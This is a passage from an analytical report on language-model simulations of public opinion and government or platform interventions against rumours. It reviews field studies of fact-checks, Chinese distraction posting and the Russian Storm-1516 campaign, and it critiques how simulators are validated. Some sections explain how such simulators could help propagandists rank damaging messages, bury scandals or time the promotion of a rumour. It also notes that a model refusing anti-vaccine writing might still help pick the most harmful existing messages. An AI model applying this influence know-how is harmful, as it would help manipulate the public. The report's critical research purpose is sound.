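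After a note appeared, right-leaning posts gained an average of 393 fewer reposts than the comparison predicted (95% confidence interval 323 to 464), a reduction of 55.1%. That implies roughly 710 further reposts without a note and 320 with one. Left-leaning posts gained an average of 198 fewer (95% confidence interval 128 to 269), a reduction of 41.8%.

Other studies differ on the size of the effect and on whether there is one. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) cites an earlier study on the platform itself in which notes cut reposts by up to 34%. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one analysis that found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and a later one, by the same researchers, that found no effect on engagement. It also cites a study in which users gained followers and engagement after one of their posts received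 a note. A correction may slow the spread of a post without reducing the audience for its author's later posts, as the title of the follower-loyalty study indicates.

Most of this agrees in direction with IntervenSim's fire story, where attention was lower with a refutation than without it. But a note's effect is the change in reposts of one misleading post, while IntervenSim forecasts attention to the whole event. A correction could stop people sharing a rumour about the fire while leading more of them to read about the fire. Both results would then be right, but an official who treated one as confirmation of the other would misjudge how much attention the fire would get that week.

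The claim that refutation brings consensus has some indirect support. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, people who saw notes beside misleading posts were better at identifying those posts, whatever their political beliefs. If people on both sides become more accurate about a fact, they may also agree more about it, though they could still disagree about whom to blame. Notes come from other users, so their success does not show that an announcement from a distrusted ministry would have the same effect.

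### Changing the subject

Many real campaigns change the subject instead of restricting a story or answering it. In 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district in south-east China. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts that government workers had written to order while posing as ordinary citizens. About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs and slogans about China's future. Almost none argued with the government's critics, although journalists and scholars had generally assumed that such commenters did.

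Because the workers might have reported only their cheerful posts to the office, King and colleagues also downloaded 167,977 posts directly from 498 of the accounts. Cheerleading made up a smaller share of these posts, at 51%, but argument still made up only 6%. Extrapolating from Zhanggong, they estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

The posts also came in bursts. On the evening after riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office reported hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim is to draw attention away from events that might bring people onto the streets. Their data support this inference but do not measure whether readers lost interest in the riots.

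IntervenSim has no equivalent of this distraction tactic, since its "publicity" gives more exposure to the story in question rather than to something else. To represent distraction, a simulator would need at least two stories that compete for the same people's time. The officials' avoidance of argument is compatible with IntervenSim's claim that responses polarise, but it may equally reflect habit or the ease of writing slogans.

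Researchers can better measure effects in a Russian campaign, Storm-1516, because they know when it introduced each story. The campaign invents stories, places them online and pays influencers to spread them until ordinary users repeat them, which researchers call narrative laundering. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) studied 11 of its stories from July 2023 to December 2024. Each falsely claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had made an extravagant purchase, such as a yacht or a Bugatti. Hardly anyone had mentioned these items in connection with the couple before, so the stories were easy to track by keyword.

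The researchers measured weekly shares of posts on X and of Google searches, from four weeks before each story to four weeks after it began. Their model is

share of story *i* in week *t* = usual share for story *i* + effect of week *t* + error

where the effect is zero in the four earlier weeks. The estimates, in percentage points above the usual share, were:

| Week | X posts about Zelenskyy with the story's keywords | X posts about Zelenskyy implying corruption | Zelenskyy searches with the story's keywords |
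|---|---|---|---|
| Usual share | about 0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Story begins | +7.6* | +6.8* | +5.3* |
| One week later | +0.9* | −0.6 | +2.5* |
| Two weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8* |
| Three weeks later | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Four weeks later | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

*Statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

Paid influencers can fill X with posts by themselves, so the rise in searches is better evidence that other people noticed the story. Some of those people were probably checking whether it was true, so the searches are not evidence that they believed it. Talk of corruption in general also rose, which suggests that the false stories did not merely replace other accusations.

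Each rise was short, and Warren and colleagues attribute the campaign's influence to repetition. 11 rises of 6.8 points average out to about one point over the study's 78 weeks, or roughly a tenth more talk of corruption than there would otherwise have been.

These estimates also depend on an assumption about what would have happened without Storm-1516, which cannot be observed. The assumption is easy to accept for the keywords, since almost nobody would have linked Zelenskyy with a Bugatti by chance. The corruption estimate is less certain because talk of corruption sometimes surged without any help from Storm-1516, and the researchers relied on a language model to identify it. Compared with human coders on 299 posts, the model found only 58% of the posts implying corruption, although it was right about 87% of those it flagged. There may also be a selection effect, because investigators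 are more likely to discover and attribute false stories that spread. The 11 stories were 17% of the campaign's known output in the period, so the unknown failures could lower the average.

Nearly every story received a fact-check, often quickly. Yet posts challenging the corruption theme made up less than 0.4% of discussion about Zelenskyy, and posts supporting it outnumbered them by more than 27 to 1. This is a serious problem for IntervenSim, which assumes that a refutation reaches every crowd agent on the day it appears. On X, a correction competes for attention with the story it corrects, and most readers of the story may never see it.

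The Storm-1516 results also suggest that attention and opinion may be less closely linked than they are in the model. Zhang and colleagues report that days of major opinion change coincide with peaks in traffic, and that larger changes come with higher peaks. Warren and colleagues note that earlier studies of Russian campaigns found no change in exposed people's attitudes, though they think those studies may have missed indirect effects, such as hearing the story from a friend. Their own data showed a sharp change in attention but did not demonstrate a change in belief. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that the campaign aims to change what people talk about, partly because politicians may mistake the conversation for public opinion.

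Storm-1516 is still active. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes a later effort to undermine international trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves. It also notes that the operation has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence.

### Removing accounts

Platforms can also remove the accounts that spread a story. Their announcements usually give the number of accounts removed, such as the 200,000 in a takedown by X that Jackson and Hendrix discuss. That number doesn't measure how much less people saw or discussed the story afterward.

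The Storm-1516 study suggests that some removals would achieve little. Warren and colleagues cite a French government analysis of 77 of the campaign's stories, which found that the stories spread mainly through paid influencers with large followings and found no widespread use of bots. When Warren and colleagues dropped all posts by the fifth of users with the fewest followers, who are more likely to be fake, the effects were similar or larger. This resembles a what-if experiment on real data, but it is crude because deleting a post from a dataset does not remove its influence on the people who read it.

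Outsiders also struggle to check what happens when accounts disappear or go quiet. After Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex, a theory spread that the attacks had silenced Russian bots. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't show this, and that researchers' shrinking access to platform data makes such claims harder to test. IntervenSim can't simulate the removal of individual accounts because its crowd consists of social groups.

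### How a simulator can return its own premise

The field studies support some of IntervenSim's claims better than others. Corrections probably do slow misleading posts, and restriction can backfire, though through a different mechanism from the one IntervenSim proposes. The claims about announcements and responses remain largely untested. The simulator's good fit to real traffic doesn't test them, because Zhang and colleagues could measure that fit only for weeks as they actually happened. They had no real traffic to compare with the weeks they altered in simulation.

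GA-S³ produced both peaks in the pork story without an announcement. The two simulators therefore give similar results for the real week but imply completely different effects of the announcement, so a good fit to the real data is weak evidence of what the announcement did.

Zhang and colleagues ran each simulation three times, but with the language model's randomness turned down, so similar results indicate that the program behaves consistently, not that a real public would respond the same way each time. They also describe some differences as significant without reporting a statistical test.

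Another difficulty is that the agents' instructions already contain many of the conclusions. The source agents receive a list that explains what each intervention is for. Prohibition reduces visibility to stop escalation, for example, and an announcement gives the event a new meaning or brings it to a close. The effects that they may expect from an intervention include "consensus building". The crowd agents have instructions of their own, which could produce several of the published findings:

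| Finding | What the crowd agents' instructions contain |
|---|---|
| Interventions change how far a story spreads | a description of a world in which interventions and discussion jointly influence the spread of information |
| Announcements bring the crowd together | advice to consider authoritative signals and group consensus when revising an opinion |
| Opinion shifts coincide with peaks in attention | guidance that stronger positive opinions generally go with higher engagement |

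The second peak in the pork story could arise this way. The announcement is an authoritative signal, so the crowd agents become more supportive. Stronger support goes with higher engagement, so views rise. Without the announcement, neither step occurs and the peak disappears. The what-if result would then reflect only the agents' instructions and would not be evidence of how parents respond.

This explanation doesn't account for every result. The pork story's first surge came with criticism, contrary to the guidance on engagement, and no instruction mentions that responses polarise or that late restriction backfires. Those results may be real discoveries, or the language model may have learned the ideas from the many articles about censorship and scandal. Even if the crowd agents receive only the name of an intervention, the word "prohibition" carries associations.

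*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) audits 576 simulation studies from 350 papers and finds that in 50.6% of the studies, the instructions imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance. One project, for example, studied how beliefs converge when fake news spreads, but told its agents to show confirmation bias. Only about a third of the studies of information diffusion and misinformation avoided such steering.

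The audit also gave the instructions to six recent language models and asked them to infer what the researchers were investigating. They succeeded 65.2% of the time. An agent that recognises the experiment may act out the expected result, as human volunteers sometimes do. An earlier pilot with older models and fewer papers found 50.8%, so better models may make this problem worse. When the researchers reproduced five published experiments under stricter rules, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

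Neutral instructions would not solve everything. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that collective results also depend on who sees what, institutional constraints and the order in which agents act. For example, even a perfectly realistic simulated parent in IntervenSim would hear the announcement sooner and more reliably than many real parents do.

### Separating discovered effects from assumed ones

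*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends using such simulations as sources of hypotheses and pre-tests, not as substitutes for field experiments. Several checks could show which hypotheses deserve a field experiment, and the first few need only more runs of the simulator.

The simplest fix is to remove the labels. The crowd agents would read the text of the statement, with no description of its purpose, instead of being told that an "announcement" has occurred. *The PIMMUR Principles* similarly allows researchers to show agents the thing under study, but not to tell them to pay attention to it. The researchers could also ask other language models to guess the hypothesis from the revised instructions, and revise the wording again if the models still guess it easily.

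A placebo intervention goes further. On the day of the real announcement, the simulated school authority would publish something irrelevant, such as new library opening hours. Combining the placebo with the label test gives four conditions. Suppose they produced these invented figures for views on the day of the second peak:

| | Labelled "announcement" | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Statement about the pork | 10 million | 4 million |
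| Library opening hours | 9 million | 3 million |

The label adds 6 million views whichever text the agents read, while the relevant statement adds only 1 million. A user who saw only the top-left figure would have attributed the peak to the statement, although the label produced most of it. The finding would deserve more confidence if the text had a large effect and the label a small one.

Researchers should also confirm that the runs match until the moment of the intervention, which would resolve the oddity in the retirement story. They could test a response, an announcement and a refutation in the same event, and repeat each condition often enough to compare its effect with ordinary variation between runs. Ye and colleagues' 30 runs per condition would be feasible at IntervenSim's eight minutes a run. If a result holds when researchers change the language model and reword the instructions,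 it is less likely to come from either.

A simulated effect can pass all these checks and still be wrong about people. Developers can also test simulated individuals against surveys and experiments, but a forecast about a whole public must be tested against a real event. They should register the forecast before the event by depositing a dated copy where they cannot alter it. The record should state the measure, the forecast with and without the intervention, and the range of uncertainty. It should also include a simple rival forecast, such as attention fading at the usual rate, because a simulator that cannot beat this adds nothing. Registering the forecast beforehand ensures that the model has not memorised the event and prevents developers from adjusting the model after seeing the result.

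Even then, an agency can observe only one of the two forecast weeks for each event. If it issues many routine statements, it could toss a coin to choose between two acceptable publication days for each one. Over enough statements, the average difference in attention between the earlier and later days would measure the effect of timing, and the agency could compare this with the difference the simulator forecast. It could not do this with a warning about spoiled pork, because parents need that at once.

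## Testing whether simulated publics behave like real ones

A simulated public can resemble a real one in its traffic, its opinions or its response to an intervention. Traffic is the easiest to match, because the simulator only has to reproduce a few daily totals and errors about different people can cancel out. To match opinions, it has to reproduce the views in each group and the amount of disagreement within it. Predicting an intervention's effect is harder still, because the simulator has to correctly predict a change.

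A simulator can predict traffic very well and still be badly wrong about the effect of an intervention. The invented figures below show daily views of the pork story, in millions, with an announcement on day five. Because they are invented, they can include the counterfactual week, which nobody could have observed.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
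| Real public, announcement | 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 38 |
| Simulator, announcement | 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 36 |
| Real public, no announcement | 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| Simulator, no announcement | 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 35 |

The simulator's average error is about 3% for the week as it actually happened, much lower than IntervenSim's 9.63%. But the announcement added 11 million views, and the simulator's estimate of that effect is only 1 million. Officials who trusted the simulator because of its low error would conclude that they could make an announcement and draw almost no extra attention. A simulator could go wrong in this way if its agents had been told to expect a second peak with or without the announcement, as the agents in GA-S³ were.

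### What researchers usually check

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, judge such tests by a standard called operational validity. A model meets this standard if its output is accurate enough for the model's purpose across the situations it is meant to cover. A simulator that is valid for one use can therefore be invalid for another.

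Few published simulators come close to meeting this standard. Of the 35 papers that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed in their preprint, 14 used resemblance to well-known social patterns, such as echo chambers, as a main test, 12 used the opinions of human or AI judges, and 12 used comparison with data from real people. Some papers had more than one main test. Only two tried to reproduce individuals' opinions or attitudes. One was S³, and the other examined whether activities satisfied needs such as food and fun. Larooij and Törnberg judged that even the most rigorous tests did not establish operational validity.

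The published version of the review also applies the worry about training data to the most common test, since a language model that simulates an echo chamber may only be repeating what researchers have written about echo chambers. A rule-based model, which isn't trained on text, could not produce an echo chamber this way.

*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) finds that the field still has no agreed way to validate its models. It recommends that researchers spend less effort on new simulators and more on shared benchmarks and open data.

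### The opinions of groups

Surveys are expensive, so a cheap check that could rule out a bad simulator early would help. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two such checks and tries them on a fact-checking task. In the task, a language model plays a man or a woman and rates how much a claim could harm particular groups if it is false.

The first check is for logical consistency. If the model also gives a rating for the average person, that rating has to lie somewhere between the men's and the women's:

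average rating = *q* × men's rating + (1 − *q*) × women's rating, with *q* between 0 and 1

If the average rating of a claim is 3 among simulated men, 5 among simulated women and 2 for both groups combined, at least one of those numbers must be wrong. In a 2025 version of the paper, Neumann and colleagues asked models for average opinions on four divisive topics, using four wordings of the request. Mistral-Large gave inconsistent answers with every wording on every topic. The newest version of GPT-3.5 they tested was consistent about abortion but not about Black Americans, illegal immigration or LGBTQ issues.

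The other check compares the model's ratings with what people who know the subject would expect. Men and women should rate "A circle is round" alike, but survey research suggests they should differ on claims about abortion. The table shows the gap between the ratings of simulated men and women, in points on the rating scale.

| Model | Obvious claims (expected: no gap) | Abortion (expected: a gap) |
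|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.25* | 2.09* |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.20* | 1.09* |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.38* | 1.27* |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Titan | 0.19* | 0.30* |

*Statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

Every model that produced a gender gap on abortion also produced one where there should be none, and the other models' responses hardly differed between men and women. Compared with a small set of ratings from real people, GPT-4 and Llama 3 each understated the gap on abortion by 0.89 points, while the oldest version of GPT-3.5 overstated it by 1.14.

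Model updates also changed the ratings. When GPT-3.5 answered as a man, its ratings of claims about Black Americans moved by 2.05 points between June 2023 and January 2024, though the claims and instructions stayed the same. IntervenSim relies on a hosted model to generate its social groups, so an update could change its simulated public without its users noticing.

The 2026 version extended the assessment to nine models. Neumann and colleagues also tried fine-tuning (training a model further on examples of the task) and putting examples in the instructions. No model or method passed both checks. That is a poor result, because a simulator could pass these checks and still be wrong about what people think. However, the results come from only one task, about gender and harmful claims, and the models named in the 2025 version are now well behind the best available.

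### Too little disagreement

A simulator can get a group's average right and still make its members too alike. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) compared political characters written by language models with data from real people. The characters had roughly the right party leanings, but they varied too little within each group, and their views followed ideological stereotypes.

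Suppose 100 parents rate the school authorities from 0 (wholly critical) to 1 (wholly supportive). Twenty give a score of 0.1, sixty give 0.5 and twenty give 0.9, for an average of 0.5. A simulator that puts all 100 at 0.5 gets the average right. But if parents organise a protest when their support falls below 0.2, the simulator misses all twenty potential protesters. IntervenSim is especially prone to this problem because each of its crowd agents represents an entire social group with a single opinion score.

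Some researchers build "digital twins", agents modelled on particular people, because the added detail might restore the variety. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which the twins did not yet reproduce those people's views.

### Predicting what a user will write

*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* tests how well language models imitate individual users. Schwager, Münker and colleagues gave a model a post or news article, asked it to write a particular user's reply, and compared the result with the user's real reply. They did this for 650 users in each of three languages, using models about the same size as the one that runs IntervenSim's agents.

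In each test, the model received a short biography of the user, up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, both or neither. The table gives the average difference in meaning between real replies in English and those predicted by Meta's Llama 3.1, on a scale from 0 (the same) to 2. The last column is for the same model after fine-tuning on the replies of 3,800 other users.

| What the model knew about the user | Original model | After fine-tuning |
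|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Earlier replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Biography and earlier replies | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Examples of a person's writing helped the original model much more than a description of the person. Given only the biography, the model also wrote replies almost five times as long as the real ones. This is a concern for simulators such as GA-S³ that define their agents by description.

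The last column gives less support to the idea of simulating individuals. Once the model had learned what replies on X generally look like, it scored 0.418 with no information about the user and 0.397 with all the available information. Most of its success came from the topic and the platform's style, and very little from information about the person.

Fine-tuning could also make a reply sound right while getting its meaning wrong. In Luxembourgish, it brought replies to about the right length but moved their meaning further from that of the real replies (the distance rose from 0.579 to 0.605 for Llama 3.1). In one English example, someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user sympathised, while the fine-tuned model told the person to be grateful for having a job. A simulator that often made this mistake would predict disagreement where real users would agree.

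A simulation with these scores could still forecast a crowd's response well. Nobody could predict exactly what a stranger will type, and some errors about individuals cancel out in an average, although errors in the same direction do not.

### When the conversation changes

A press office wants to know whether different wording would change the response. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, examined how far simulated users change their minds when someone else in the conversation says something different. They took 1,821 Reddit conversations about three families of AI models and had a language model judge whether a user was negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1) about the product. They then rewrote the last message from another person and had the model judge the user's stance again.

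With GPT-5.2 as the simulator, the average stance started at 0.179. A paraphrase of the message lowered it by 0.007, a fuller explanation raised it by 0.031, and extra arguments raised it by 0.080. Replacing the message with a meme raised it by 0.088, but also turned more users against the product than the text revisions did. The paper reports the last two changes as increases of 44.8% and 49.3% over the starting value, but they are small on a scale two points wide. The four revisions ranked in the same order in 1,200 further conversations about subjects such as nuclear energy and the keto diet.

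The paraphrases made reassuringly little difference on average, although users who moved in opposite directions would cancel out. By contrast, the same model was very sensitive to layout in Ye and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. A model's robustness can evidently vary by task, so a test on Reddit stances would not show whether a simulation of a food scandal is robust.

The study by Zhang, Shan and colleagues did not measure what real users thought. Before rewriting anything, they tested whether the simulator could infer a user's stance without seeing the user's final message. In 77.6% of cases, its inference matched that of a language model that had read the message. The figure therefore measures agreement between two machine readings of a conversation, and it doesn't show that added arguments would persuade anyone. The researchers describe the shifts as changes in simulated stance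 and leave the comparison with people to later work.

*Green Bots versus Red Bots* did compare changes of mind with human results. Al Ali and colleagues ran 1,080 structured dialogues between agents with different personalities to see which styles of argument persuaded whom. The patterns matched theory's predictions, but the agents changed their beliefs more than people do. Larooij and Törnberg's review describes a similar result for OASIS, the simulator with a feed algorithm, where agents copied an early like or dislike on a comment more strongly than people do. Simulated people seem too easily influenced, which would make almost any intervention look more powerful than it is.

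### The case for optimism

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from experiments whose results are already known. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which researchers showed different groups different messages and compared their answers. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 play many different Americans responding to each message, and took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

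The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in Nature in 2026 with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author. It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and again finds a strong correlation, similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 did well only because its training data described the experiments. Several openly available models also did well, so the result does not depend on one company's product.

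GPT-4 predicted the order of effects much better than their size. Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the Nature paper, notes that it estimated effects at about twice their real size. This fits the pattern of simulated agents being too easily influenced. The predictions were also somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

The researchers also ran a harder test on 15 megastudies, which are experiments that compare many interventions on the same outcome. The correlations across 606 effects were lower than in the main archive, though comparable to those of pooled experts. A press office choosing among several drafts faces a task more like a megastudy. The main archive covers different subjects, which may make large effects easier to tell from small ones, so the figure of 0.85 is probably too optimistic for the press office's task.

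In a survey experiment, every participant sees the message and answers immediately, without discussing it with anyone. The archive of these experiments supports the claim that a language model can estimate people's first reactions to a text. Even a perfect score on it would not show that the model can predict how people react over a week as they respond to one another.

Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, think researchers can overcome the known weaknesses of these simulations, and suggest how. To increase diversity, a modeller could base each agent on a long interview with a real person. To stop agents from tailoring their answers to please the user, the modeller could ask the language model to predict responses as an expert would, instead of playing a character. Other weaknesses they list include bias, poor performance in new situations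 and what they call alienness, where a result looks accurate but comes from a process unlike a human's. The title of *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), a study of simulated susceptibility to misinformation, describes an error that could produce such results.

For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and other exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. In July 2025, Anthis thought another year of work could bring substantial improvements if other researchers joined in (Stanford, 2025). In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, their best model matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better. But Neumann and colleagues' fine-tuned models still failed their basic checks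 in 2026, so more training does not reliably solve the problem.

### How accurate a simulator has to be

Someone planning an influence operation mainly needs to know which of several messages will work best. A simulator that doubles every effect still puts the messages in the right order. Its ranking need not be very good either, as long as it beats the planner's own intuition. If predicted and real effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the chance of picking the better of two randomly chosen messages is

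chance = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

| Correlation between predicted and real effects | Chance of picking the better message |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.85 | 82% |

A planner whose guesses correlate with reality at 0.2 would gain from a simulator that correlates at 0.4, even though most scientists would call that simulator a poor instrument. Pooling usually improves a forecast because individual errors cancel out, so a model that matches pooled human forecasts probably does better than one person working alone. According to Bickley, the Nature study found that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone, so even a planner with good intuition could benefit.

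The Nature team tested a harmful use of this kind by examining whether GPT-4 could identify the social-media content most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley concludes that a model might refuse to write anti-vaccine messages yet help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing collection. The person would not need an accurate estimate of how many vaccinations each message would prevent.

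Flattening limits such uses. An operation meant to enrage a small minority needs a simulator that represents that minority well, and the evidence suggests simulators do this badly. A simulator would be more useful for picking a message with broad appeal.

A public authority needs a simulator to predict the size of an intervention's effect as well as rank the options, because it must weigh the benefit against the drawbacks. Suppose a health agency decides that a statement is worth the extra attention only if it raises parents' trust by at least 3 points. If the simulator forecasts 4 points and the true effect is 2, the agency will publish the statement when it should have kept to its existing advice, even if the simulator ranked all the possible statements perfectly. The agency also needs to know whether the statement would harm any group, however small.

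If the simulator always doubled effects, the agency could simply halve them. Developers can look for such a rule by fitting a line to past interventions:

real effect = *a* + *b* × predicted effect

Perfect calibration gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and a simulator that doubles every effect gives *b* = 0.5. But *b* may differ between vaccine messages and food scandals, or between a trusted agency and a distrusted one, so a correction estimated from American survey experiments might not apply to a food scandal at a Chinese school cafeteria.

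It is safer to collect some human data on the actual question. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated samples too unreliable to replace people, and study ways to combine the two. One family of methods, called prediction-powered, uses real answers to correct the model:

corrected effect = simulated effect in a large sample + (real effect − simulated effect) in a small sample

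Suppose a simulator predicts that an apology will raise trust by 10 points in a large simulated sample. An agency then tests the apology on a few hundred real parents. Their trust rises by 4 points, but the simulator had predicted 9 for them. The corrected estimate is 10 + (4 − 9) = 5 points. The simulator makes this estimate more precise if it captures real differences between parents. Otherwise, the agency has to rely on the survey.

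### What a validation report should contain

A validation report should start by stating the decision the simulator will inform, because operational validity depends on the simulator's purpose. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) makes the related argument that researchers should limit their claims to what LLM-based simulations can support. Developers can test the claim that a simulator forecasts total views of Chinese education stories over seven days, but the claim that it "simulates public opinion" is too vague to test.

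The report should then give the results for traffic, opinions and intervention effects separately, so that a good score for one cannot stand in for another. For each, a reader needs to know how a simple alternative performed on the same cases, such as last week's average or a panel of human forecasters. The rest of the report should include:

1. The events and people in the test, with dates, and whether the events took place after the language model's training data ended.
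2. The spread of opinion within each group as well as the average, with separate errors for minorities and for people at the extremes.
3. For interventions, the correlation between predicted and real effects among options of the same kind, together with the values of *a* and *b*. The correlation tells a reader how well the simulator ranks options, and *a* and *b* show whether its effect sizes can be trusted.
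4. How much the results change with different wording, a different language model or a repeated run.
5. The tests that the simulator failed, and any claims the developers have dropped as a result.
6. The exact version of every language model in the system.

If no real intervention was available for comparison, the report should say plainly that the effects are untested. What-if runs cannot replace this comparison, since the agents' instructions may already contain the answer. When a provider updates or retires one of the models, the developers have to repeat the tests.

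## From forecasting responses to choosing interventions

A what-if run answers a question that the user already has, such as what would happen if the school authority made its announcement on day two. *Intervention search* runs a simulator over many possible interventions and returns the one with the best result. It needs a list of options, a simulator to forecast the outcome of each, and a score for judging the outcomes:

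chosen intervention = the option *x* with the highest score(forecast for *x*)

Only the score reflects what the user wants. The forecasts below are invented and are for the week after the pork story broke. Polarisation here measures how widely opinions are spread.

| Intervention | Views (millions) | Average support for the authorities (0 to 1) | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
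| Announcement on day 2 | 36 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Announcement on day 5 | 38 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Response by an opinion leader on day 3 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Prohibition on day 2 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

A health agency that wants to lower polarisation would choose the announcement on day 2. Officials who want to bury the scandal would choose the prohibition, and a propagandist who wants parents to quarrel would choose the opinion leader's response. All three can use the stored results of the same five runs and only need to sort the table by a different column.

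### Reversing the goal

Researchers have already turned a goal round in this way. Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis had used a mathematical model of a social network to look for ways to reduce polarisation and disagreement. Chen and Rácz (2020), in *Network disruption*, took the same model and measures and asked how an attacker could increase them. Each person *i* in the model has a fixed private opinion *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and keeps averaging it with the opinions *z*ⱼ that friends express:

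new *z*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ + sum of *w*ᵢⱼ*z*ⱼ) ÷ (1 + sum of *w*ᵢⱼ)

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between *i* and *j*. Polarisation is the sum of the squared distances between people's final opinions and the average. The earlier study minimises polarisation and disagreement, while Chen and Rácz maximise them. The studies also differ in what they allow the planner to change. Musco and colleagues alter the connections between people, while Chen and Rácz's attacker takes over accounts.

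Chen and Rácz proved that an attacker with *k* accounts can raise polarisation by at most 3*k*. In most of their tests, including those on Reddit and Twitter data, the increase was proportional to *k*. A simple rule of thumb often did nearly as well as their best search method, so a sophisticated search may add less to an attack than expected. *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (2023) found that an attacker who knows only who is connected to whom can still do a fair share of the damage possible for one who also knows everyone's opinions, if initial disagreement is not very high. These results are about equations, and nobody has tested them on a real public. *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (2020), which studies several hostile goals in the same model, notes that the averaging of opinions between connected people dampens planted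 opinions, although a network's connections can also heighten the disagreement.

### Warning of a rumour's rise

In *MF-LLM* (2025), Mi, Yang and colleagues go from forecasting a rumour to planning when to act against it. MF stands for "mean field", a method that replaces interactions between individuals with one between each individual and the population as a whole. One language model reads the latest posts and updates a roughly 200-word summary of what people think and feel. Another reads that summary and a user's profile, then writes the user's next post. The new posts go into the next summary. A run can start with real posts, so a forecast can begin partway through an event.

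Mi and colleagues used about 5,000 events on Weibo, each with responses from 100 to 1,000 users, and set aside 1,000 events for testing. They trained the summarising model to keep only what helps predict the next posts. Their main measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the simulated mix of reactions matches the real one. MF-LLM scored 0.512, which is 47% lower than the 0.966 of agents given only their own profile and the topic. That is a weak baseline, because those agents were not shown what anyone else had said. In a separate comparison, a model fine-tuned on real posts but without the summary scored 0.753, against 0.481 for MF-LLM. This gap is smaller, at 36%, but it is better evidence for the method.

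For planning, the timing of a change matters as much as the mix of reactions. In a debate about raising the retirement age, MF-LLM predicted the peak of anger to within three steps, while two rival methods predicted it more than 20 steps too late. A step is a round of posts rather than a fixed length of time, so an official would still have to convert the forecast into hours.

In their main test case, Mi and colleagues demonstrated planning on a Weibo rumour that organisers of the London Olympics had changed the spacing of the hurdles, causing the Chinese hurdler Liu Xiang to drop out. They started forecasts from the real posts up to steps 20, 34, 43 and 70, and the later forecasts were more accurate. At step 70, the predicted prevalence of the rumour was 0.645, and the real figure was 0.643. The forecast from step 34 showed the rumour rising, which the researchers treated as an early warning.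 They then simulated an intervention at that step, which slowed the rumour for a while before it rebounded. Adding a second intervention at step 80 kept it down.

The earliest warnings are the most useful, but they come from the least accurate forecasts. Mi and colleagues also do not say what either intervention consisted of, and they had no real interventions to compare the results with. The Liu Xiang rumour began to decline at about step 75 without intervention, so it would probably have faded whatever officials did at step 80. Outside events are another difficulty. A burst of reposts without comment changed the course of the rumour, and the simulation reproduced the change only when the researchers added the burst themselves.

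The warning is equally useful to the people spreading the rumour. They can save their money when the rumour is forecast to rise on its own, and promote it when it is forecast to fade.

### Tuning a platform automatically

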